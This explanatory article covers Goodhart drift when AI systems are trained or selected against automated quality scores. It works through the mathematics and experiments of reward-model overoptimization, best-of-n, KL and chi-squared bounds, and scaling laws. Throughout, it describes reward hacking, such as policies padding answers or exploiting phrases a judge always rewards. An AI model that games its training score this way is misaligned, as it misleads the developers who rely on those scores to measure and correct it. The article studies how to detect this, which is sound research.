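# Goodhart drift when an automated quality score is the training target: detecting it and checking the score against human ratings

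## Automated scores, training targets and human ratings

Developers often train an AI system, or select among its outputs, to raise an automated quality score, which is a formula or model that rates outputs without a person. The score can keep rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls, and this growing gap is called Goodhart drift. In *The PESQetarian* (2024), de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues trained a model to clean up noisy speech, using PESQ, a standard speech-quality formula, as the target. On test recordings, the model's output scored 3.82 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.97 for the untreated recordings. But ten audio experts who listened to samples rated the output below the untreated recordings.

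### Why developers use automated scores

Careful human ratings are the usual way to measure real quality, the property that a score stands for, but they are slow to collect. In that listening test, ten experts each graded five versions of ten recordings, so comparing three models once took 500 ratings. A training run with 1,000 steps and 500 outputs to grade at each step would need half a million ratings, and each batch would have to be finished before the next step could begin.

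Human ratings are also noisy. De Oliveira and colleagues point out that small panels and varying conditions make listening tests hard to reproduce. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add that properties such as truthfulness are hard to define with a simple algorithm. Developers therefore settle for one of several kinds of approximation.

The oldest scores are fixed formulas. BLEU, for translation, and ROUGE, for summaries, count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. PESQ aligns a processed recording with the clean original, passes both through a model of human hearing, and converts the total difference between them into a predicted listener rating. The International Telecommunication Union made PESQ a standard in 2001 and replaced it in 2011, but speech researchers still use it widely. These formulas take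 little compute and give repeatable results, but they measure only what their designers included.

Learned metrics replace the formula with a neural network that developers train on human ratings of one kind of output. For example, CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022, predicts the human rating from the source sentence and the translation, without a reference text.

A reward model is also a trained network, but its training data are usually comparisons. People see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one, and the model learns to assign each output a number, its reward, that predicts those choices. The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

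$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The formula predicts an even split when two outputs have equal rewards, and predicts that 73% of people will prefer the output whose reward is higher by 1. It uses only the difference between the rewards, so the absolute level has no meaning by itself. An average reward that rises from 2 to 4 during training does not show that the outputs became twice as good.

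A language-model judge needs no special training. A developer prompts a general language model to grade an output, sometimes with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. A rubric for a medical answer might give two points for naming a danger sign and one for saying when to see a doctor. Wang and colleagues argue that when a judge replaces human raters, the target becomes one model's approximation of what people value, including that model's blind spots. They find a narrower version of this problem in programs that check a final answer or run tests on code. Such a program gives full marks to a correct answer even if the reasoning behind it is invented.

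### How a score becomes a target

These scores cause no trouble when people use them only to measure a system. Drift occurs only under optimisation pressure, which is how hard a process pushes a system towards high scores.

Reinforcement learning usually optimizes a score most strongly. The system produces outputs, each output receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. This cycle often repeats thousands of times, and developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. If a score has a differentiable version, as PESQ does, developers can skip the trial and error and use the score's gradient to adjust the parameters directly.

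Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs for the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model's parameters. A larger n puts more optimization pressure on the score. Translation systems do much the same when they generate several candidate translations and use a metric to choose among them. If developers then train the model on the selected outputs, the method becomes rejection sampling, which is one way to filter training data by score. Developers can also filter existing text by having a judge grade a large collection and training on the highest-scoring part. In that case the pressure is easy to overlook because the score isn't part of the training objective.

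An automated score can also be the target of prompt optimization, in which the model stays fixed. A search program rewrites the model's instructions, scores the outputs under each version and keeps the highest-scoring version. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that this kind of search can drift or collapse when real outcomes do not anchor the objective.

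Training steps, values of n and rounds of prompt search have no common unit. For methods that change how likely a language model is to give each output, researchers often use KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far the optimised system's output distribution has moved from the starting one. In words: draw outputs from the optimised system, ask how many times more probable each one is now than it was at the start, take the logarithm, and average. As a formula, with P for the optimised system and Q for the starting one:

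$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\log P(x) - \log Q(x)\right]$$

If a model gives two answers with equal probability before training, and gives them 90% and 10% of the time afterwards, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. A value of zero means nothing has changed. Swapping P and Q gives 0.51, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although people in the field often call it one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) notes that reinforcement learning typically moves a model much further by this measure than best-of-n does.

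Developers also use the KL divergence to limit how far training moves the model from its starting point. In the common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the algorithm maximises the reward minus a constant times this divergence. The penalty is largest when the model favours outputs that the starting model would almost never have produced. The reward model has probably seen the fewest examples of such outputs, so its scores for them are the least reliable.

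### Goodhart's law

The name comes from monetary policy. In 1970 the Bank of England published estimates by Charles Goodhart, one of its economists, of how the demand for money depended on incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, so interest rates alone should have been able to control the money supply. The Bank took this as one argument for dropping direct limits on bank lending. But in 1972 and 1973 the broad money supply grew far faster than the relationship predicted.

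In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalls being struck that similar relationships became unreliable in most developed countries in those years, and that the worst breakdown almost always came in whichever definition of money the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. In Britain, the relationship for narrow money, which the Bank of England had not preferred, held up. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart put much of the blame on the change of regime itself, which led banks to compete for deposits in new ways.

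Goodhart turned the observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The better-known wording comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was commenting on examination results and adapting a line that Keith Hoskin had published a year earlier in a chapter on accountability. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which sorts such failures into four kinds, says that a similar law by the social scientist Donald Campbell arguably came before Goodhart's.

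Goodhart's sentence describes a tendency under pressure. Strathern's is too strong if taken literally, because it would make training on any score pointless, whereas Lambert describes the typical pattern as real quality improving at first and then getting worse. Neither sentence indicates how much pressure a particular score can withstand, which can only be determined by measurement.

### Drift, overfitting and scores that were poor from the start

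People often describe drift as "overfitting to the metric", which invites confusion with ordinary overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples, and its results improve on those examples while getting worse on new examples of the same task. A developer can therefore catch the problem by applying the same measure to fresh data.

That remedy does not work for drift. As Lambert explains, the model really has become better at getting a high score, on new inputs as well as old ones, but a higher score no longer reliably means progress toward the goal. The speech model scored 3.82 on recordings that were not in its training data. Overfitting can still contribute to drift, since a reward model that has overfitted its own comparison data has more errors for the system to exploit.

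A score that was poor to begin with is a different problem again. If a developer grades medical answers by their spelling, the score says little about accuracy before any training, and there is no relationship for optimisation to break. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build this into a formal definition of reward hacking, the usual name in reinforcement learning for gaming a flawed reward. Their definition has two parts:

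- The score must correlate positively with the true reward on behaviour sampled from the starting system.
- The system that maximises the score must then earn less true reward than the starting system did.

One example is traffic control. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable score. But a controller that maximises average speed achieves less true reward than typical human driving.

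Goodhart drift is somewhat broader than this, because the gap can grow without quality ever dropping below its starting level. *CHASE* (2026) studied documents that were repeatedly optimised for search ranking. Over 20 rounds, closeness to the ranking target became a worse guide to independently judged quality, yet quality itself stayed fairly level in several subject areas, so checking only for a fall in quality would have missed the change. To tell drift from a score that was poor from the start, a developer needs to measure how well the score tracks real quality both before and after optimisation.

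### Measuring agreement with a correlation

The usual measure of how closely automated scores track human ratings is a correlation coefficient between the two for the same items. Each of the three common coefficients runs from −1 (complete reversal) through 0 (no association of the kind it measures) to 1 (perfect agreement).

Pearson's r measures how closely the pairs of values lie along a straight line. It divides the covariance of the two sets of values by the product of their standard deviations, so it depends on the values themselves, and a single extreme score can shift it a good deal. Spearman's rho is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of values. With n items, no ties, and d for the difference between an item's two ranks, it simplifies to:

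$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

When there are no ties, Kendall's tau is the difference between the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in the same order and the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau and Spearman's rho are both rank correlations, so they suit reward models well, because the scale of a reward is arbitrary.

Suppose a score and an expert each rank the same five outputs, with 1 as the best.

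| Output | Rank by score | Rank by expert | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so rho is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. Five outputs make ten pairs. The two rankings order eight pairs the same way and two differently (A with B and D with E), so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Because the same data give different values, a rho from one study can't be compared directly with a tau from another. Tau is more direct to interpret, since 0.6 means that the score and the expert order 80% of pairs the same way.

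Both coefficients give a mistake at the top of the list the same weight as one at the bottom, but mistakes at the top matter more under optimisation. Best-of-5 with this score would pick output A, the expert's second choice. If the expert had ranked the outputs 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 instead, rho and tau would still be 0.8 and 0.6, but best-of-5 would pick the expert's first choice.

Real figures are often lower than in this example. *CHASE* reports a Spearman's rho of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66) between its automated quality measure and human annotators' judgments. Agreement among the annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement.

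A correlation also depends on whether the analyst compares single outputs or the average scores of whole systems. A metric can correlate well with human ratings at one level and poorly at the other.

### Two fields with one problem

Researchers on evaluation metrics have long compared automated scores with human ratings. In machine translation, a yearly exercise that Callison-Burch and colleagues popularised in 2007 tests metrics against human judgements. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes how research on reward models nevertheless developed largely separately from this work.

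From about 2016, researchers used reinforcement learning to train translation, captioning and summarisation systems on word-overlap scores, and some of those systems drifted, learning to produce disfluent text that scored well. Researchers responded by combining the score with ordinary training objectives or by adding hand-made rewards. Metrics that compare meaning instead of wording later reduced the problem. Reward models came from separate work on games and robots in 2017, and researchers applied them to text summarisation in 2020. The 2020 study compared ROUGE with its human preference data but, as Gehrmann notes, did not use the newer metrics that compare meaning.

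To see whether the split had lasted, Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and sorted the works they cited by keyword. Citations from one field to another made up less than 10% of the total, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other reward-model papers. Sorting by keyword is imprecise, since an abstract can mention a "metric" in passing and a paper about a metric may not use the word. But a small experiment supports the same conclusion. On a set of hard English-to-Chinese comparisons from a reward-model benchmark, CometKiwi, a translation metric then three years old, identified the translation that human raters preferred 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. For Chinese into English, CometKiwi scored 59% and GPT-4o 77%, so the older metric was no general replacement. The paper introducing the benchmark had called for more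 sophisticated methods without testing any translation metric.

Gehrmann wants the two fields to share methods, including tests of how well scores rank individual outputs. But Gehrmann argues against merging them, citing Goodhart's law, because everyone in a single field could end up optimising for the same few benchmarks.

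## What the mathematics says about optimising an imperfect score

The four kinds of failure that Manheim and Garrabrant separate differ in how much damage they do. Their paper expands on a post by Garrabrant, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates all of them with basketball:

- Regressional: outputs with high scores tend to have lucky errors as well as good quality. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who is 6′3″.
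- Extremal: the relationship seen in ordinary cases breaks down at extreme scores. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: score and quality go together, but someone raises the score by a route that leaves quality alone. A person who notices that good players are tall, and practises basketball in order to grow, makes this mistake.
- Adversarial: someone with a different goal learns what the score is and games it. Hopeful players lie about their height.

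*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of causal Goodhart in language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimisation then yields longer answers that are no better. The paper describes its models as too weak for adversarial strategies and says its results might not hold for stronger ones.

The remedies differ too. If the only problem is regressional, the highest-scoring output is still the best choice. In the extremal case, it helps to stop short of the highest scores, but it is hard to know where to stop because the behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the two cases to that between interpolation and extrapolation. According to Garrabrant's post, causal failures disappear when a developer only chooses among outputs that already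 exist. This is one reason best-of-n and reinforcement learning can fail differently under the same score. Training can teach a model to pad every answer, whereas best-of-n can only pick answers that happened to come out long.

### Noise alone makes a score disappoint

The regressional case is simple enough to work out in full. Let X be an output's quality and Z the score's error. Both follow normal distributions centred on zero, they are independent, and the score is S = X + Z. For any number k, the covariance of X − kS with S is Var(X) − k(Var(X) + Var(Z)). Choose k to make this zero. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so X − kS averages zero whatever the score is. Outputs with score s therefore have average quality ks:

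$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}\, s$$

The slope of expected quality against score is the square of the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.7, the slope is 0.49, so an output that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 0.98 points above average in quality.

Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 10 outputs then has an average score of 2.20 and an average quality of 1.08. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the averages are 4.63 and 2.27. The gap between score and quality grows from 1.12 to 2.36, which counts as Goodhart drift, but quality also more than doubles. A developer who knows the slope can multiply every score by it to get an unbiased forecast of quality, though this doesn't change which output scores highest.

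Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error is independent of quality. If the two have covariance c, the slope for high scores becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z) + 2c}$$

The numerator of the slope is the covariance between quality and the score, so the slope can be negative only if the score was already negatively correlated with quality before anyone optimised it. A normal model can therefore produce steady improvement or steady decline, but not the rise and fall that people usually associate with Goodhart's law.

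Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that as the score threshold rises, the correlation between score and quality among the outputs above it shrinks towards zero. Average quality still keeps rising, provided that quality varies more than error does. They call this "benign" Goodhart. A weak correlation among top-scoring outputs, an effect related to range restriction, therefore does not by itself show that optimisation has done harm.

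### The tail of the error

Quality can fall after rising only if some assumption of the normal model fails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, keep the error independent of quality but change its distribution. They select only the top-scoring fraction of outputs and study what happens as that fraction shrinks. The result depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they grow.

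If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, average quality rises as the selection threshold rises, then levels off. Above a certain threshold, the score has no correlation with quality. If the error instead follows a power law, which makes huge errors much more common, average quality rises and then falls back to where it was with no selection. This happens because only a huge error can produce a top score, and a little extra quality hardly changes how large that error must be. Huge errors are equally common among good and bad outputs, so the top scorers are close to a random sample.

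The effect of optimising the score depends on how the tails of the quality and error distributions compare. If both follow power laws and quality has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and quality among top outputs approaches 1. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* reports numerical results for log-normal error in which quality rises, falls and then rises above its first peak. El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not prove this and warn that the computation may be unreliable.

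They draw a rule of thumb from the power-law case. If the overall correlation is ρ, the fraction of outputs kept should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1). That means keeping at least about the top half when the correlation is 0.9, and the top 14% when it is 0.99. Safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, which few automated scores could come near. But the rule is rough and can be far too cautious. In their example with power laws for both quality and error, the rule sets the limit at about the top 1 in 256, while the harm starts at around 1 in 4 million.

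If the score's error is independent of quality, a better output always has a better chance of a high score, so selecting by score can't push average quality below its starting level. Average quality can fall below that level only if the errors depend on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst outputs have the heaviest-tailed errors. Average quality then falls without limit as selection tightens, even though the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of quality. Heavier tails are not always worse, however. In a different example where errors depend on quality, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that a lighter tail makes quality collapse faster.

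Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the usual KL penalty may not protect against heavy-tailed error in the score. Suppose a system keeps nearly all its behaviour but, with a probability proportional to 1/t, produces an output that scores at least t. The average score rises by roughly the same amount whatever the value of t, but the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. The system can therefore reach any average score with almost no penalty and with quality no better than at the start. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises quality without limit.

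Kwa and colleagues then looked at two open reward models of the time. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the scores from one, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly normal. A search for strings with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added less than 0.03 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. This suggests light tails, at least for those models. But Kwa and colleagues think the other assumption, independence, fails in practice. The length example above seems to support this, because the error is larger for padded answers.

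Many scores cannot have a heavy upper tail because the scale stops at 5 or at 100%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that a capped score may still have huge errors if outputs can be arbitrarily bad, because a terrible output could get a top score. They call this part of their argument speculative, since error and quality are then clearly not independent and their main theorems no longer apply.

### The shape of the curve under best-of-n

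For best-of-n, the whole path of quality follows from one function. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, replace each score with its percentile u, from 0 to 1. All n draws fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's percentile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. If m(u) is the average quality of outputs at percentile u, the expected quality of the winner is

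$$\int_0^1 m(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

They derive four possible shapes as n grows: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall (which they call "reward hacking"), and a fall followed by a rise ("reward grokking"). A larger n puts more weight on the top percentiles, so the eventual direction depends on whether quality rises or falls with the score at the very top, where a random sample contains few outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a rise followed by a fall in accuracy on a set of school maths problems.

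Khalaf and colleagues' theorem that the curve can turn at most once for any bounded measure of quality is too strong. If m(u) = u − 1.776u² + 0.924u³, expected quality rises from 0.139 at n = 1 to 0.148 at n = 2, falls to 0.140 at n = 10, and then climbs back towards 0.148. The result holds if m(u) turns no more than once. This matters because their method for choosing n searches for a single peak. The method also needs real quality measurements for a sample of outputs, or a stronger model's scores in their place, so it can't be run on the original score alone.

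Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A system has five possible outputs:

| Output | Frequency | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The score is nearly right for the three common outputs and badly wrong for the two rare ones. Its correlation with quality is 0.93. Average quality is 0.31 for a single draw and peaks at 0.68 for best-of-8. It falls to 0.29 by best-of-100, slightly worse than a single draw, and approaches 0.10 as the number of draws grows and output e is selected more often.

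Wahi also tries a score whose largest error falls on output a, the most common one, and quality declines from the first extra draw. That score has a correlation of −0.43 with quality on ordinary outputs, so a modest sample of human ratings would have shown that it was poor before any optimisation, though the score in the table would probably pass the same check.

### A flaw in one output per thousand

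Now suppose the flaw is even rarer. One output in 1,000 gets the top score despite having the worst possible quality, perhaps because it contains a phrase that a language-model judge always rewards. For all other outputs, the score equals the quality, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.994.

An audit of 200 random outputs misses the flaw with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. Best-of-1,000, meanwhile, returns a flawed output whenever at least one turns up among the candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The average quality of the selected output is

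$$0.999^n \times \frac{n}{n+1}$$

The first factor is the chance that no candidate has the flaw, and the second is the average of the best of n evenly spread values. Quality starts at 0.50, peaks at 0.94 when n = 31, falls below its starting level at n = 693, and is 0.37 at n = 1,000.

The damage comes entirely from the dependence between error and quality, since the one large error falls on the worst outputs. Heavy tails are not a cause, because both score and quality stay between 0 and 1. Wahi notes more generally that a class of mistakes can be too rare to affect a judge's measured agreement with reference labels and still dominate the optimised outputs. A developer should therefore draw the audit sample from the selected outputs. A sample of five best-of-1,000 winners would include at least one flawed output more than 99% of the time.

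### What a correlation can guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* partly answers what a good correlation does guarantee. If the score s and the quality x are each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the starting system's outputs, the average of s·x on those outputs is the correlation r. An r-correlated proxy is a score with r above zero. On this scale, reward hacking means that optimisation has brought the average of x below 0.

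The guarantee uses chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the optimised distribution P has moved from the starting distribution Q:

$$\chi^2(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum \frac{(P - Q)^2}{Q}$$

KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio P/Q, while chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself, so chi-squared penalises outputs that used to be very rare much more heavily than KL does.

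The proof takes a few lines. The quantity s − rx is the part of the score that quality does not account for. On the starting outputs it has mean 0 and variance 1 − r², so its mean on the optimised outputs is the sum of (P − Q)(s − rx). Divide the first factor by √Q and multiply the second by √Q. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which caps a sum of products, then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[s] - r\,\mathbb{E}_P[x] \;\le\; \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$$

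and rearranging gives a lower bound on the true improvement:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[x] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_P[s] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With r = 0.7, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the gain in score exceeds 0.714 × √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. For best-of-n with evenly spread scores, the score gain is √3(n − 1)/(n + 1) and the divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). As n increases, the score gain cannot exceed 1.73 but the divergence keeps growing, and at n = 9 the guaranteed improvement is exactly zero.

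Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the result. They consider every possible measure of quality that has correlation r with the score and solve for the one that makes a given system look worst. Its average is

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_P[s] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_P[s]^2}$$

The table compares both results for r = 0.7 with the gain when average quality rises linearly with the score. All gains are in standard deviations.

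| n | Gain in score | Gain in quality, straight-line case | Lower bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 1.39 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 1.53 | 1.07 | −0.57 | −0.51 |

The exact worst case turns positive under the same condition as the original bound, so the zero at n = 9 is not caused by looseness in the bound. A correlation of 0.7 is compatible both with a quality gain of 0.97 and with no gain at all. However, the worst case is deliberately unfavourable, and a guaranteed gain of zero does not mean that optimisation will fail. *Correlated Proxies* includes an example in which another system is better on both score and quality, but the bound still can't rise above zero.

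The idea did fairly well when tested as a training penalty. *Correlated Proxies* reports an experiment in reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a larger reward model standing in for real quality. Training without a penalty lowered the larger model's score from 16.37 to 9.16, while a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94 and a KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The difference between the two penalties is small, given that the KL results varied by about 0.27 between runs. Both penalty results are for the best strength tried, and choosing that strength required access to the true reward. Liu and colleagues instead train directly against the worst case, which requires the developer to supply a value for r.

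Both guarantees assume that the optimised system produces only outputs that the starting system could also have produced. Liu and colleagues note that the correlation does not constrain the quality of any other outputs, which can be arbitrarily bad. A language model usually gives every possible text some tiny probability, so the assumption technically holds, but training that makes very unlikely texts common can make the chi-squared divergence so large that the bound is useless. Best-of-n is safer in this respect because every candidate comes from the starting system.

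The other assumption is that the developer knows r. For the score with a flaw in one output per thousand, the true r of 0.994 keeps the bound above zero until n is about 500, fairly close to the 693 at which quality drops below its starting level. But if the developer audited 200 outputs and none had the flaw, the measured correlation would be exactly 1. The penalty term would then be zero, and the formula would imply that quality rises as much as the score at any n.

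## Experiments in which a larger model stands in for human judges

The formulas in the previous section give a quality curve only if we already know how the score's errors behave. Nobody knows this in advance for a real reward model, so researchers have to measure the curve by collecting quality ratings at many levels of optimisation pressure. Collecting that many human ratings is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a model in place of human judges, and much of the later work on drift copies their design.

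### How the experiment works

One large reward model, the gold model, counts as the truth. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (6B) from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system for following instructions. The experiment runs as follows:

1. A language model answers each of many written instructions more than once.
2. The gold model scores pairs of answers to the same instruction, and the answer with the higher gold score counts as preferred. This produces 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers keep 10,000 for testing.
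3. New reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, train on the other 90,000. They learn which answer won but never see the gold scores.
4. The researchers optimise a language model, called the policy, against one of the new reward models, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n.
5. At each stage they score the policy's outputs with the gold model as well.

They then shift and rescale the scores so that the policy starts at zero and one unit is one standard deviation of gold score.

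The gold model is larger than the models that learn from it in order to mimic the difficulty of learning human preferences. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which reuses the design to test groups of reward models, explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. A small model faces a similar limit when it learns from a much larger one.

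Results for a single question are erratic, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. For a test question asking what is full of holes but still holds water, best-of-10 selection with a 12M reward model returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado. The small reward model scored it much higher than the sponge answer (0.90 against 0.23), but its gold score was −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

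### Two laws for the rise and fall

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, the standard formula for the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d depends only on n. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score R closely follows one law for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

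The constants α and β come from fitting the data, and they differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon the errors offset that rise.

The peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1. Substituting these distances into the laws gives the height of each peak.

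| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

(A chart caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the highest gold score, but that is the distance at which the peak occurs.)

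With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values invented for this example, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4, n is about 147, and the gain is one standard deviation. At ten times that n, 94% of the gain remains, and it falls to zero only when n reaches about 24 million. If a real reward model behaves like this, a developer who picks n somewhat too large loses little of the gain.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, and the law held when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. This test extended the curve by only 30%, because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so the sixty-fold increase in n raised d from about 2.4 to 3.2. The reinforcement-learning law had a weaker test. The researchers fitted its constants to the early part of each run and extended the curve over the rest, but they had chosen the form of the law after seeing all the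 data.

Neither law can be right everywhere, so both are best read as good fits over the range people have tested. The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues say it probably fails there. They tried versions with a finite slope, but these extrapolated worse. The best-of-n parabola eventually falls without limit, whereas the integral in the previous section implies that bounded quality must level off as n grows. Gao and colleagues also found no satisfactory formula for the reward model's own score, so they can forecast quality but not the gap between score and quality.

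In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and it takes a much larger KL divergence to reach the same gold score than with best-of-n. A KL divergence of 10 therefore corresponds to different gold scores under the two methods. The curves for the two methods are much closer together when gold score is plotted against the reward model's score, though reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two scores and reaches a higher peak gold score.

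### Reward-model size, data, policy size and the KL penalty

Larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores. With the policy and the number of comparisons fixed, both best-of-n constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed and β fell as the reward model grew. The peak's position is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 20. Because the trends are smooth, Gao and colleagues could forecast the best gold score from the size of the reward model.

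More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. New comparisons lowered the loss more than repeated passes over the same ones. The average loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons.

The 6B policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the 1.2B policy and had almost the same gap between the two scores, although a more capable policy might be expected to find a reward model's flaws sooner. It gained less because it started from a better position. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which gathers evidence on how safety problems change with scale, sets it beside an older finding that more capable agents often exploit badly specified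 rewards. It would therefore be unwise to assume that a stronger policy exploits a reward model no more than a weaker one does.

Gao and colleagues also tried different strengths of KL penalty and found that the penalty didn't change the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It only made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run would. But it raised the reward model's score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores, so they left it out of their other runs. They warn that the result may depend heavily on training settings. If it holds elsewhere, a KL penalty can keep a policy from going far past the peak gold score but can't raise that peak. This is compatible with the benefit of the KL penalty in the *Correlated Proxies* experiment, which was measured against a run that had gone well past its best point.

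### Do the laws hold for newer models?

The original experiments used GPT-3 models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, went back to the design with newer open models and also offered an explanation for the square root. Suppose that gold scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a policy has moved by a KL divergence of K. A standard inequality from information theory then limits its average gain, for any positive number t:

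$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), or about 1.41σd. So quality can rise at most in proportion to d, however good the reward model is. The infinite slope in the reinforcement-learning law breaks this limit, which supports the view that the law fails near zero.

The amount of training data sets a second limit. A set of M comparisons mentions at most 2M different outputs, and in this simplified model it reveals nothing about the others. Choosing the best of 2M draws from a normal distribution gains only about σ√(2 ln 2M). Together the limits give

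$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

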